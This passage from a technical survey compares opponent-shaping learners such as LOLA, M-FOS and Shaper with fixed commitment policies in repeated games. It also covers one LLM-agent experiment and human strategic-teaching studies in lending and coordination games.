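| Leader's rule | Leader's total if the learner goes by totals | Leader's total if the learner best-responds to the whole rule |
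|---|---|---|
| Top until Mid's deficit equals the rounds left, then Bottom | 900 | −1,000 |
| Bottom, with a threat to mix | about −1,000 | 1,992 |

Both rules are fixed policies over a larger state, but the first works through payoffs the learner has already seen, while the second works only if the learner expects the leader to react, as it would with a commitment. Cooijmans and colleagues make a similar distinction, noting that "opponent shaping" usually refers to exploiting how the opponent learns, although fixed policies with threats, such as tit-for-tat or extortion, can have similar effects.

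*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* includes a case between fixed commitment and dynamic shaping. Its "look-ahead" learner sees the shaper's policy for the next episode and takes a thousand gradient steps towards the best response before playing. This removes the lag that the shaper exploits in a naive learner. The shaper trained against this learner settled on a policy close to Press and Dyson's extortion. Shaping therefore came to resemble a fixed commitment when the learner adapted fully to each policy.

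Even the look-ahead learner takes each policy as given and ignores the meta-policy that chose it. According to the paper, a learner that knows its opponent can change could overcome extortion by punishing it. To learn this from experience, it would have to compare how its strategies did across many whole trials, each of which lasts 1,000 rounds in the Top and Bottom game.

### When both players shape

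A learner that takes the leader's adaptation into account has started to shape the leader, and the first premise no longer holds, because neither player's rule can be taken as given. Arslantas and colleagues show that the learners' estimates, which are the state of a decision process when one player is strategic, become the state of a game when two are, so the best policy for each strategic player depends on what the other does. If the two have directly opposed payoffs, there is still an equilibrium in which both use fixed policies over that state. In other games there may be many equilibria, and the third premise is not enough to select one.

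The regress is easiest to see in LOLA, the method that Foerster and colleagues introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. A LOLA agent assumes that the other player will take one naive gradient step and takes the effect of its own policy on that step into account. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a general form. Let $\theta$ be the shaper's parameters, $J$ its expected return, and $\eta$ the other player's internal state, which may be its parameters, as in LOLA, or its beliefs. Then

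$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \Big(\frac{\partial \eta}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\top} \frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta}.$$

The first term is what the shaper gains by changing its own play while the other player's stays fixed. The second is what it gains by changing the other player's play. A leader choosing a commitment has a similar second term, but Garrido-Merchán explains that the leader's term uses the other player's fully adapted response, whereas LOLA's uses the response after one learning step.

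To calculate the second term, the shaper needs to know how the other player updates. LOLA assumes a naive learner, which is wrong if the other player also uses LOLA. An agent could assume that its opponent uses LOLA, but it would then be wrong about an opponent that makes the same assumption about it. Cooijmans and colleagues point out that the agent's model never matches the opponent's actual learning, however many levels it adds. They look instead for a value function that is consistent with its own use. Let $x$ contain both players' policies and $f(x)$ their returns. The function they want satisfies

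$$V(x) = f(x) + \gamma V(x'), \qquad x' = x + \alpha \bar\nabla V(x),$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later updates, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\bar\nabla$ means that each player follows the gradient of its own value. Both players climb $V$, and $V$ already takes into account that they do. Since the definition is circular, Cooijmans and colleagues train a neural network to satisfy it approximately.

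*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* avoids the recursion by training two shapers against each other without giving either a model of how the other learns. This is ordinary learning in a game with many equilibria, so the result depends heavily on the starting point. The paper therefore pairs each shaper with naive learners at first and gradually replaces them with other shapers. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shapers then learn to cooperate with each other, largely by playing tit-for-tat.

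Neither method rules out a player one level higher. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* suggests that a "Meta-M-FOS" agent trained against M-FOS agents while they are still learning could exploit them. The Meta-M-FOS agent's state would include the M-FOS agent's meta-policy.

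## Experiments with trained agents

Researchers who train a shaper usually compare it with a naive learner in the same role. If the shaper earns more, it has probably influenced the other player, but a fixed policy might have influenced that player just as well. In the battle of the sexes, for example, a leader who always chooses the opera also does better than a naive learner that settles for the football. To show that the shaper gained by changing its policy, an experimenter has to compare it with the best fixed policy trained against the same learner, which most experiments don't do.

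The payoffs can partly make up for its absence. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that has fully adapted to a fixed policy earns at least the payoff of mutual defection, because it could get that much by always defecting. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this limits a fixed policy to 13/3 (about 4.33) points per round. Extortion approaches this limit as the extortion factor rises. A leader that scores above the limit, or holds the learner below 1, is profiting from a learner that has not finished adapting. A fixed policy can also do this for a while. For example, a constant defector earns 5 points per round from a cooperative learner until the learner learns to defect.

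### Looking one step ahead

LOLA, the oldest of the methods in these experiments, aims for a high return after the other player's next naive gradient step. Write $\phi$ for the leader's policy, $\psi$ for the learner's, and $V_L$ and $V_N$ for their expected returns. The leader follows the gradient, with respect to $\phi$, of

$$V_L\big(\phi,\ \psi + \eta\, \nabla_\psi V_N(\phi, \psi)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learner's step size. The leader's policy appears twice because it also affects the learner's step, and as *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) explains, LOLA differentiates through that step.

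Suppose that in the battle of the sexes the leader chooses the opera with probability 0.7 and the learner with probability 0.28, and the learner's step size is 0.1. A naive leader's gradient is $3 \times 0.28 - 1 = -0.16$, so it moves towards football, and both players eventually end up there. A LOLA leader predicts that the learner's next step will raise the learner's probability to 0.29, which makes the direct part of the leader's gradient −0.13. But each small increase in the leader's probability of choosing the opera also raises the learner's next probability by 0.3 times as much, and the leader's expected payoff rises by 1.1 times the increase in the learner's probability. This adds $0.3 \times 1.1 = 0.33$, for a total of 0.20, so the leader moves towards the opera and the learner follows.

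*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* compares LOLA with naive learning in a prisoner's dilemma where each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator −3. Two naive learners averaged −1.98 each. Against a naive learner, LOLA had a perfect model of how its opponent updates but averaged only −1.30, while the opponent averaged −1.52. Nobody trained a fixed policy for comparison, but a leader that held to tit-for-tat would get −1 per round once the learner had learned to cooperate. LOLA's advantage over naive learning is therefore not evidence that a leader has to change its policy.

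### A fixed policy trained on the whole learning path

Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *The Good Shepherd*, looked for the fixed policy that earns the most while a learner adapts to it. Their leader maximises

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} V_L(\phi, \psi_t), \qquad \psi_{t+1} = \psi_t + \eta\, \nabla_\psi V_N(\phi, \psi_t),$$

with the same $\phi$ in every term. In the simplest games, a learner with a random starting policy takes 50 gradient steps against the leader. The training procedure then adjusts the leader slightly and brings in a new learner, and it repeats this 10,000 times. The leader's policy changes only between learners, so no learner ever faces a moving target.

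The experiments covered 12 repeated games, each with two players and two actions. The leader remembered one round. Its trained policy was compared with other fixed policies, including constant cooperation, constant defection, tit-for-tat and a policy trained with LOLA. In 11 of the games, the trained policy only matched the best of these. It did better in the prisoner's dilemma, where the leader can use an extortion-like policy. So in most small games, a leader that has to hold one policy can pick it from a short list instead of training it.

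A further experiment used a resource game in which four participants each receive an endowment and decide how much of it to put into a common pool. The pool grows by 60 per cent, and the leader, here called a mechanism, divides it among them, aiming to raise their total welfare. If the mechanism always splits the pool equally, a participant gets back only 0.4 for each unit contributed and does best by contributing nothing. If it splits the pool in proportion to contributions, a participant gets back 1.6 for each unit, and everyone who best-responds contributes everything.

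No mechanism can improve on that final outcome, so with learners who follow their gradients, a trained mechanism can beat the proportional rule only by getting them there sooner. The proportional rule leaves plenty of room for this, since a simulated participant with an endowment of 0.3 and the experiment's step size of 0.1 would raise the share it contributes by only 18 percentage points in ten steps. The trained mechanism did achieve higher welfare than the proportional rule and the other alternatives. It seems that a fixed policy can influence the course of learning as well as its final outcome.

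Balaguer and colleagues recruited 236 groups of four people. After a game with equal splits, each group played ten rounds under each of two mechanisms, with the order balanced across groups. The trained mechanism again did better. However, many participants dropped out, and the experimenters replaced their responses with random contributions, which they later removed from the analysis. The random contributions made up 39 per cent of all responses, so the people who stayed were often adapting to partners who contributed at random. Balaguer and colleagues never tested a mechanism that changed its rule over time, either with people or with simulated learners.

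### Taking away the learner's lag

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs from −3 to 0, *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* reports an average payoff of −0.51 for M-FOS and −2.14 for the naive learner. The learner could have guaranteed itself −2 by always defecting. An extortioner with a fixed policy cannot keep a learner below −2 once the learner has adapted, so M-FOS must have gained from the lag in the learner's updates.

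M-FOS's own score is weaker evidence. A fixed policy can earn at most −0.5 in this version of the game, when the learner always cooperates and the leader cooperates half the time. M-FOS came close to this ceiling but did not exceed it. The result also depended on how the researchers trained the meta-policy. The scores above come from PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. With a genetic algorithm, M-FOS averaged −0.745 and the learner averaged −1.69, well above the learner's guarantee. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* replicated the PPO result and reports about −0.48 for M-FOS and −2.17 for the learner in each of two runs.

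M-FOS's extortion-like policy scored an average of −0.71 against the look-ahead learner, which adapts to each policy before playing. That score corresponds to an extortion factor of about 3 if the learner cooperated fully.

Comparing these two learners isolates the effect of lag because M-FOS was free to change its policy against both. Let $B(\phi)$ be the policy of a learner that has fully adapted to $\phi$. If the learner always adapts before it plays, the leader's total over the run is

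$$\sum_t V_L\big(\phi_t, B(\phi_t)\big).$$

Each term depends only on the leader's policy for that episode, so the leader does best by repeating the policy with the highest term. Against a naive learner, $\psi_t$ also depends on the policies the leader used earlier, so the leader can gain by preparing the learner in one episode and exploiting it in the next. Because the game, the payoffs and the leader's options are the same in both cases, the difference of 0.20 per round is what M-FOS gained from the lag.

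This estimate assumes that training worked equally well against both learners. An ideal extortioner could have earned nearly −0.5 from a learner that always best-responds, so M-FOS fell about 0.2 short. Perhaps a thousand gradient steps did not always bring the learner to its best response, or perhaps the training stopped at a mediocre policy. Either way, the gap could be smaller or disappear with better training. The experiment also did not test a naive learner against the best fixed policy, which is the other half of the comparison.

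### Shapers against a trained fixed policy

Khan and colleagues ran that comparison in five games. They trained a Good Shepherd agent, M-FOS and their own agent, Shaper, against naive learners. The Good Shepherd agent, which sees at most one round of history, was the fixed policy. The table gives the leader's average payoff first. The top two rows are payoffs per round, averaged over 20 learners, and the others are payoffs per episode, averaged over 100 seeds.

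| Game | Fixed policy | M-FOS | Shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −1.0, −1.3 | −0.6, −2.3 | −0.1, −2.8 |
| Matching pennies | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.8, −0.8 | 0.9, −0.9 |
| Prisoner's dilemma gridworld | 16.16, 24.35 | 15.49, 23.88 | 22.44, 21.49 |
| Matching pennies gridworld | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.11, −0.11 | 0.14, −0.14 |
| Coin Game | 5.44, −4.17 | 3.13, 2.27 | 4.63, −3.35 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as before, Shaper averaged −0.1, above the ceiling of −0.5, while the learner averaged −2.8. These averages are possible only if the learner cooperates in nearly every round and Shaper defects in about nine out of ten. If the learner had just been slow to react, the fixed policy could have done nearly as well by always defecting, but it earned only −1.0.

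The contrast is clearest in matching pennies, a zero-sum game. A learner can hold any fixed policy to an average of zero by randomising evenly, or do better if the policy favours one side. A leader that keeps changing its policy can stay ahead of the learner's updates. Deng and colleagues' limit for constant-sum games does not apply, because a learner that loses 0.9 per round has at least that much regret per round.

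In the gridworld versions, agents see only part of the grid. They collect coins of two types, then fire a beam at each other to trigger a payoff. An agent's mix of coins sets its mixed strategy, so holding one "cooperate" coin and three "defect" coins counts as cooperating a quarter of the time. Shaper's lead over the fixed policy shrinks to 0.14 per episode in matching pennies but remains large in the prisoner's dilemma, where the two players also earn more in total. In that game, Shaper picks up most of the "defect" coins early on, so the learner can collect little except "cooperate" coins and learns that these earn reward.

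The fixed policy won the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid with one coin of each player's colour. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The fixed policy's lead of 0.81 is far too large to be chance, since the sampling error over 100 seeds is about 0.09.

Khan and colleagues conclude that the Coin Game is a poor test of shaping, for two reasons. First, late in training, the leader already knows how to move around the grid and a new learner does not, so the leader can take every coin before the learner reaches one, which stops the learner from learning anything. Second, the positions on the grid show what the players have just done, so an agent without memory can retaliate by looking at the board. If both players and a coin are on one square, one player has almost certainly just taken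 the other's coin, because this arrangement arises by chance only 0.12 per cent of the time, and only at the start.

These flaws explain why Shaper's memory gave it no advantage, but not why it did worse. A network with memory can learn to ignore that memory, so an ideally trained Shaper would score at least as well as a fixed policy. It probably did worse because a larger space of policies is harder to search. Poor training could also affect comparisons that favour the shaper, since a poorly trained fixed policy would make changing one's policy look more useful than it is. This objection doesn't apply to the matching pennies result, because no fixed policy could have earned a lasting profit there.

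Clearing Shaper's memory provides a second control. In the test where the learner stopped updating after two episodes, Shaper earned −0.8 per round with its memory intact and −1.25 with its memory cleared after every episode. Both cases used the same kind of network, so this gap is harder to attribute to a difference in training.

### Freezing a shaper

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (November 2026) reports the newest experiment, which tests the role of change in another way. Its agent, DUOS, has a trained update rule. DUOS starts each run with a random policy and plays 50 matches of 20 rounds, updating its policy after each match. It never sees the learner's parameters, rewards or update rule.

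In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both players cooperated about half the time at first. By the end, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9 per cent of rounds and DUOS in 16.4 per cent. When the researchers repeated each run with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the first match, the learner cooperated in 14.1 per cent of rounds.

The control shows that DUOS's last policy could not have produced the learner's cooperation on its own. That policy mostly defects, and it earns a high reward only after earlier policies have led the learner to cooperate. But a shaper's final policy may work badly if used throughout, just as playing Bottom from the start fails in Deng and colleagues' game. A fair comparison would use a policy trained to stay fixed, and such a policy can make a learner cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues trained two LOLA agents that looked 20 steps ahead, froze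 one of their policies and paired it with a new naive learner. The frozen policy extorted the learner into unfair cooperation.

DUOS averaged 3.96 per round against the naive learner, below the ceiling of 4.33 for fixed policies. Press and Dyson's extortioner with a factor of 5 reached 3.94 without changing its policy, though only once its partner had fully adapted. The learner averaged 0.90 against DUOS, slightly below the 1 point it could have guaranteed itself, so DUOS profited from the learner's lag. It is unknown how much more DUOS earned than the best fixed policy would have over the same 50 matches.

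### Shaping between language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, from October 2025, extends these experiments to language models. Both players are copies of Gemma-2-2b, a small open model, and each chooses an action by producing a single token. Each trial has five 20-round episodes. The learner's weights change after every episode, and the shaper's change only after the whole trial. The learner's prompt describes the game and the last round. The shaper's prompt also includes a count of how often each outcome has occurred since the trial began. When training ends, the two models play 100 games with their weights frozen.

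The table compares the results with the most a fixed policy could earn from a fully adapted learner, a maximum that can be calculated from the payoffs. The prisoner's dilemma here pays 4, 3, 1 and 0, and in the version with a bonus the shaper gets 6 for mutual cooperation. In chicken, going straight pays 3 if the other player swerves, but both players get −5 if neither swerves.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper, learner | Ceiling for a fixed policy |
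|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 | 3.67 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99, −0.99 | 0 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98, 1.01 | 3 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 | 4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with bonus | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88, 2.86 | 6 |

In the last three games, a leader could earn as much as the shaper did by holding one obvious policy in each: always going straight in chicken, always hunting stag, or playing tit-for-tat for the bonus. The shaper's large gains over naive learning in these games show that one language model can influence what another learns, but a fixed commitment could explain all of these gains.

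The other two results exceed the ceiling. In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner came to cooperate almost all the time for 0.10 points per round, even though defecting would have earned it at least 1. During training, the shaper cut its own cooperation sharply, held it steady for a while, and then lowered it slowly. It did this faster with learners that started out more cooperative. Constant defection would probably not have worked as well, because two naive learners with the same starting point both learned to defect. A trained extortioner might have done better than either, but the experiment did not include one.

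In matching pennies, the researchers cut the learner's learning rate to a tenth of its usual value because naive learners settled on predictable strategies at the normal rate. A learner that adapts this slowly may be unusually easy to exploit.

The only control was a naive learner whose prompt also included counts of the outcomes in the current episode. It did no better than an ordinary naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies. In chicken it seemed to gain, earning 2.60 points to its partner's 1.38, but when its partner used different letters for the two actions, it earned 1 and its partner 3. The letters affected how the untrained partner played at first, and the pair settled on whichever equilibrium was closer to that initial play. So extra information does not turn a naive learner into a shaper. The experiments with this control didn't test how much the best fixed policy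 would have earned.

### Learning from many games at once

Learners that train in batches are harder to shape. Suppose a learner plays a hundred games in parallel and makes one update based on all of them. If the leader cooperates once in one of those games, it loses as much as it would with a single game, but its effect on the update is only a hundredth as large. The updated learner then plays all hundred games, so the total benefit to the leader is about the same. A training method that credits the leader's move only with what happens later in the same game leaves out 99 per cent of that benefit, and so scores cooperating as a mistake.

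Meulemans and colleagues corrected this with COALA-PG, a method that averages later rewards over all the parallel games and scales down the rewards from the current episode to match. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way defected little in the early episodes of a run, then exploited the learner's cooperation towards the end. Agents with the same network but trained with M-FOS's rule defected from the beginning and earned less.

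The method also worked in a game where two players harvest apples beside a river. Apples grow faster if somebody cleans the river, and each player can temporarily freeze the other by "zapping" it. The trained agent got its naive partner to do more of the cleaning and less of the zapping. The partner still earned more than it did with leaders trained by other methods, because there were more apples to pick.

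Meulemans and colleagues compared COALA-PG with other ways of training a shaper, but did not train a best fixed policy. Their record of play does show the leader switching from cooperation to exploitation within a single run. But the M-FOS-trained defectors are a weak stand-in for a fixed policy, because the training rule that produced them failed.

### Learning within an episode

In all these experiments, the learner's parameters change between episodes, but a model with memory can also adapt while its parameters stay the same. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained recurrent networks to play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against partners with randomly chosen one-round policies. The networks had no information about which partner they faced, but they learned to infer its policy from its moves and settle on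 a good response within the episode.

The researchers then froze one of these networks and trained a new agent against it. The frozen network could no longer learn in the usual sense, but it still adapted to its partner during each episode, and the new agent learned to extort it. A leader in this setting manipulates the network's memory, which resets when the episode ends, so it has to teach and exploit the network within 100 rounds.

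Mutual cooperation in this version pays 1 and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator −1. The extortioner earned about 0.9 per round with one training method and about 1.25 with another. Both figures are below the 1.5 that an ideal fixed extortioner could earn from a fully adapted learner, and 0.9 is also below the 1 that tit-for-tat would earn from a partner that always cooperated. The results show that learning within an episode makes an agent vulnerable to influence, but Weis and colleagues did not train a best fixed policy for comparison, so it is unclear whether the influencer needs to change its policy. The extortioner that earned 1.25 played irregularly, which suggests a more complicated strategy than ordinary extortion, but a fixed policy might have earned the same.

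### When both players shape

Two LOLA agents in the prisoner's dilemma typically learn to play tit-for-tat. According to Foerster and colleagues, this reciprocity emerges only because each agent differentiates through the other's learning step. But each agent wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" because a LOLA agent expects to shape its partner without having to adapt to its partner's shaping.

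Meulemans and colleagues explain why this mistaken assumption can still lead to cooperation. A LOLA agent imagines a naive learner that starts from its partner's current policy. If the agent looks only a few steps ahead, the imagined learner stays close to the real partner, who is also trying to extort. The prospect of influencing the learner then draws the agent away from defection, and the partner's resistance draws it away from extortion towards cooperation. With 20 steps of look-ahead, the imagined learner has moved too far from the real partner, so only the incentive to extort remains and both agents score badly. Cooperation also depends on the size of the learner's imagined steps, which *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) varies by changing the learning rate that each LOLA agent attributes to the other. At very low rates both agents defect, but mutual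 cooperation is almost certain when the assumed rate is about three times the true one.

Other shapers can face the same two pressures if they train with both naive learners and shapers. Meulemans and colleagues found that agents in mixed groups learned to cooperate with each other, even when they started out always defecting. Groups of only shapers kept defecting, because no agent adapted to the others within a run, so none discovered that it could teach another to cooperate.

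Weis and colleagues obtained a similar result without separating naive learners from shapers. Their agents spent half their episodes with random fixed policies and half with each other. To do well against the fixed policies, an agent has to adapt to its partner, which makes it open to extortion by the other learning agents. Early in training, the agents tried to extort each other at the start of an episode and became more cooperative as it went on. By the end of training, they cooperated reliably. Agents that never met the random policies ended up defecting. So did agents that knew from the start whom they were playing, since they no longer needed to adapt to their partner's behaviour. In a separate test, two agents that had each learned to extort a frozen network began to cooperate when paired, though with the less stable of the two training methods, some pairs later went back to defecting.

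Refusing to yield is riskier in Chicken, where two players who both do so crash. In the version that *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* uses, each player loses 100 points in a crash, and two LOLA agents averaged −85.96. Against M-FOS, a more capable shaper, LOLA won by committing early. M-FOS started from a random policy, and after a single update LOLA was already heading straight with high probability. M-FOS could do little except swerve, and lost by −0.94 to 0.87. When M-FOS could also choose its initial policy, it influenced LOLA's first update and won by 0.5 to −1.5.

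The tournament in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* includes a milder version of chicken, where each player gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. M-FOS and Shaper had trained only against naive learners, and each earned about 3.9 points per round against them, close to the maximum of 4. Against each other, M-FOS averaged 0.06 and Shaper 0.26. Across all opponents, the naive learner scored higher than both.

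## Teaching and exploiting human learners

People who play the same partner repeatedly sometimes give up payoff now to change what the partner does later. Economists call this strategic teaching. The term covers both fixed commitment, such as holding one action until the partner adapts to it, and dynamic shaping, such as building trust and then betraying it. Few experiments with people were designed to compare the two, but the round-by-round records often show which one a teacher used.

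### How people learn

A teacher needs some idea of how its partner learns. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2002), in *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games*, describe the partner with a rule called experience-weighted attraction, or EWA. The learner keeps a score $A_j$ for each action $j$ and updates it after every round:

$$A_j(t) = \frac{\phi\, N(t-1)\, A_j(t-1) + w_j\, u_j(t)}{N(t)}, \qquad N(t) = \phi(1-\rho)\,N(t-1) + 1.$$

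Here $u_j(t)$ is what action $j$ earned in round $t$, or would have earned if the learner had taken it. The weight $w_j$ is 1 for the action the learner took and $\delta$ for the others, so a low $\delta$ describes someone who gives little weight to missed opportunities. The parameter $\phi$ sets how much of the past scores carries over each round, and $\rho$ determines whether scores accumulate or are averaged. The learner plays each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda A_j}$.

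Several learners from earlier sections are special cases of this rule. With $\phi$, $\delta$ and $\rho$ all equal to 1, the scores are running totals and the rule is multiplicative weights. Setting $\rho$ to 0 instead gives a noisy version of fictitious play. If $\phi$ is 0 as well, the learner responds only to the last round, as Schipper's firm did.

People do not settle on any one of these. In a later book chapter, Camerer, Ho and Chong plot estimates from 20 data sets, and the parameters vary widely from game to game. They therefore developed a version in which the learner compares the partner's latest move with the partner's whole record and forgets more when the move is surprising. If a partner makes the same choice nine times and a different one on the tenth, $\phi$ falls from 1 to 0.19.

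A learner like this would be hard to exploit by playing Top and then Bottom. Suppose it accumulates scores, gives full weight to missed payoffs and always picks the action with the highest score. When the leader switches to Bottom after 500 rounds of Top, $\phi$ drops to 0.004, which erases nearly all of Mid's 500-point deficit. The learner plays Right once and then Mid for the rest of the game. The leader loses almost 1,000 points, whereas the same schedule earned 900 points against a learner that forgot nothing.

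It is less certain how closely real people resemble this learner. Across seven games, the self-adjusting rule predicted 51 per cent of the choices of people whose data were not used to fit it, compared with 40 per cent for a form of fictitious play that discounts older rounds.

### Borrowers who repay until the end

Camerer and colleagues studied teaching using data from an experiment in which a borrower meets eight lenders in turn. Each lender sees what happened to the earlier ones.

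| Outcome | Lender earns | Borrower earns |
|---|---|---|
| No loan | 10 | 10 |
| Loan, repaid | 40 | 60 |
| Loan, default | −100 | 150 |

Unlike the others, a few borrowers earned nothing by defaulting, so they had a reason to repay every time. Lenders knew how common these honest borrowers were but could not identify them.

An ordinary borrower who defaults on the first loan and never gets another earns 220 over the eight periods. Repaying every loan earns 480, and repaying seven loans before defaulting on the eighth earns 570. Changing policy at the end therefore beats always repaying, but a fixed commitment to repay only some of the time would earn more. Lending is worthwhile whenever the chance of repayment is at least 11/14, so a borrower who could commit to repaying with that probability would average about 79 per period, or 634 in all. Eight periods are too few to demonstrate such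 a commitment, because a lender who sees an early default can't tell a borrower who defaults three times in fourteen from one who always will.

In the teaching model, some borrowers are sophisticated. They use EWA to forecast how lenders will react, and value an action $j$ in period $t$ by

$$\sum_r P_t(r)\,\pi(j,r) \;+\; \max_J \sum_{v=t+1}^{8} \sum_r P_v(r \mid j, J)\,\pi(J_v, r),$$

where $r$ is the lender's decision, $P$ the forecast, $\pi$ the borrower's payoff, and $J$ a plan for the remaining periods. The first sum favours default. The second adds the effect on later lenders, and it shrinks as the end approaches, so the same formula recommends repaying at first and defaulting later.

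The subjects behaved much like this. Each session repeated the eight-period sequence many times. By the later sequences, lenders nearly always lent in the early periods and rarely lent in periods 7 and 8. Borrowers seldom defaulted early but usually defaulted on loans made in the last two periods. This is good evidence that people change their policy depending on the period.

Camerer and colleagues fitted the model to 70 per cent of the sequences and tested it on the rest. It predicted 75.8 per cent of choices correctly and classed 89 per cent of borrowers as teachers. The rival model, in which players reason about each other's types but make random errors, predicted 72.3 per cent, but only by assuming that 91 per cent of ordinary borrowers would act as if honest. Earlier studies had put that figure between 10 and 20 per cent. The rival model also failed to predict the sharp rise in defaults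 near the end of the sequences.

The advantage is modest, and it is better evidence of how borrowers think than of what their teaching earned. Two further papers extend the test to 28 sessions, some of them with entry games, in which an established player wants a series of potential entrants to believe that it will fight them. *Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* (2002) again finds that the teaching model fits only modestly better than its rival. *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information* (Chong, Camerer and Ho, 2005) estimates that most long-run players are sophisticated. It also finds that short-run players become more sophisticated with experience, so a manoeuvre that works on beginners may stop working.

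### Teaching a partner to coordinate

A teacher whose goal is an equilibrium can keep playing its part of that equilibrium until the partner plays the other part. Hyndman, Ozbay and colleagues (2012), in *Convergence*, had students play two games, each with three actions and a single pure-strategy equilibrium, for 20 rounds with the same partner. In every round, the students also stated what they expected their partner to do, and the experimenters paid them for accuracy.

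Stated beliefs help identify teaching. A student who plays the equilibrium action when their own stated beliefs imply that another action would pay more is either making a mistake or trying to influence the partner. If the choices that went against students' stated beliefs were random mistakes, about a third of them would be the equilibrium action. In the first ten rounds, the share was 62 per cent in one game and 46 per cent in the other.

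About half the pairs reached the equilibrium and stayed there, 17 of 32 in the first game and 16 of 32 in the second. Usually one player settled on the equilibrium action first, three or four rounds before expecting the partner to follow. Most of these early movers began in the first round. Part of the gap between action and expectation could come from how Hyndman and colleagues sorted the players, since they defined the early movers by when their actions settled. But the pattern grew stronger when they left out everyone who settled in round one.

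Successful teaching was quick. When one player settled before the other, the second followed after 3.15 rounds on average. Students who failed held out for 5.64 rounds on average before giving up. In one pair, the teacher played the equilibrium action ten times in a row. The partner happened to play the matching action three times during that stretch, but never came to expect the teacher to continue. The partner would have earned 37 per cent more by playing the matching action consistently from round four.

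To see why some partners didn't follow, Hyndman and colleagues estimated how fast each student forgot. In their model, a round counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one after it. If a partner has seen a long run of other actions, then $n$ rounds of teaching raise its expectation of the equilibrium action to about

$$1 - \gamma^n.$$

In the first game, $\gamma$ averaged 0.56 among the students who followed a teacher and 0.85 among those whose pairs never settled. After three rounds of teaching, the first kind of learner would reach 83 per cent, but the second only 39 per cent. The slower learner would need eleven rounds to reach 83 per cent, about twice as many as the average unsuccessful teacher lasted.

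These teachers used fixed commitment, at least until they gave up. The experimenters then made teaching harder. In one treatment, students met a new partner every round, and in another they could not see their partner's payoffs, so they could not work out what to teach. The table shows how often students played the equilibrium action in rounds 11 to 20.

| Treatment | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
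| Same partner, all payoffs visible | 64.5% | 55.3% |
| Same partner, own payoffs only | 32.9% | 17.9% |
| New partner every round | 36.0% | 7.0% |

Learning rules based only on past play do not predict these drops. Still, players can reach an equilibrium without a teacher. When the experimenters extended the first game to 60 rounds with changing partners, the students chose the equilibrium action 93 per cent of the time in the last ten rounds. They had gradually abandoned actions that were always worse than another action, which was possible in that game but not in the second.

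Asking about beliefs may itself have encouraged teaching. Without those questions, only a quarter of pairs settled in the second game, though with 20 pairs the difference could be due to chance. In the first game, slightly more pairs settled without the questions than with them.

### What people choose to teach

The teacher had little choice of target in those games. *Dumbing down rational players* (Terracol and Vaksmann, 2009) used a game with three equilibria, two that each favoured a different player and one that was a compromise. It found that more persistent teachers could reach their favourite at the other player's expense. Hyndman and colleagues re-analysed the data and found that nine of the 17 pairs had settled after 30 rounds, five on the row player's favourite, four on the column player's and none on the compromise. Agreement also took longer when both players tried to teach, and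 only three pairs had settled by round 20.

People also respond to the incentives for teaching. In *Learning and Sophistication*, Hyndman, Terracol and Vaksmann (2009) compared four games, each with a good and a bad equilibrium. They varied how much a teacher gained by reaching the good equilibrium and how much they lost by trying for it alone. When the gain was high and the loss low, 53 per cent of pairs settled on the good equilibrium. When the gain was low and the loss high, 27 per cent did, and 40 per cent settled on the bad one.

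The clearest switch from teaching to exploiting comes from an experiment by Fehr, Kübler and Danz, which Hyndman and colleagues also re-analysed. The game's only equilibrium was worse for both players than another outcome, which they could reach only if the column player resisted a tempting alternative. Six of 27 pairs reached the better outcome and held it until the last round, when all six column players took the alternative. They dropped their commitment once it could no longer influence their partners. The exploitation lasted one round, so nearly all of their gain came from the commitment.

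### People against learning algorithms

When two people play each other, it is hard to know who is learning from whom. *Rage Against the Machines* (Duersch, Kolb and colleagues, 2008) reduced this uncertainty by pairing people over the internet with computers programmed to follow one of five learning rules: best response to the last round, fictitious play, imitation, reinforcement learning, or trial and error. The participants did not know which rule they faced, or that it was a standard one. Many still taught the computer, and they exploited every rule except imitation.

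The duopolist described earlier, who flooded the market every fourth round, was a participant in this experiment playing against the best-response rule. In Schipper's theory, the best way to control a short-sighted partner is to move steadily in one direction, rather than cycle, if raising one player's action always makes a higher action more attractive to the other, or always makes it less attractive. The duopoly doesn't meet this condition because it has a price floor. Once the price is zero, producing more cannot lower it further, so cycling can be the best play.

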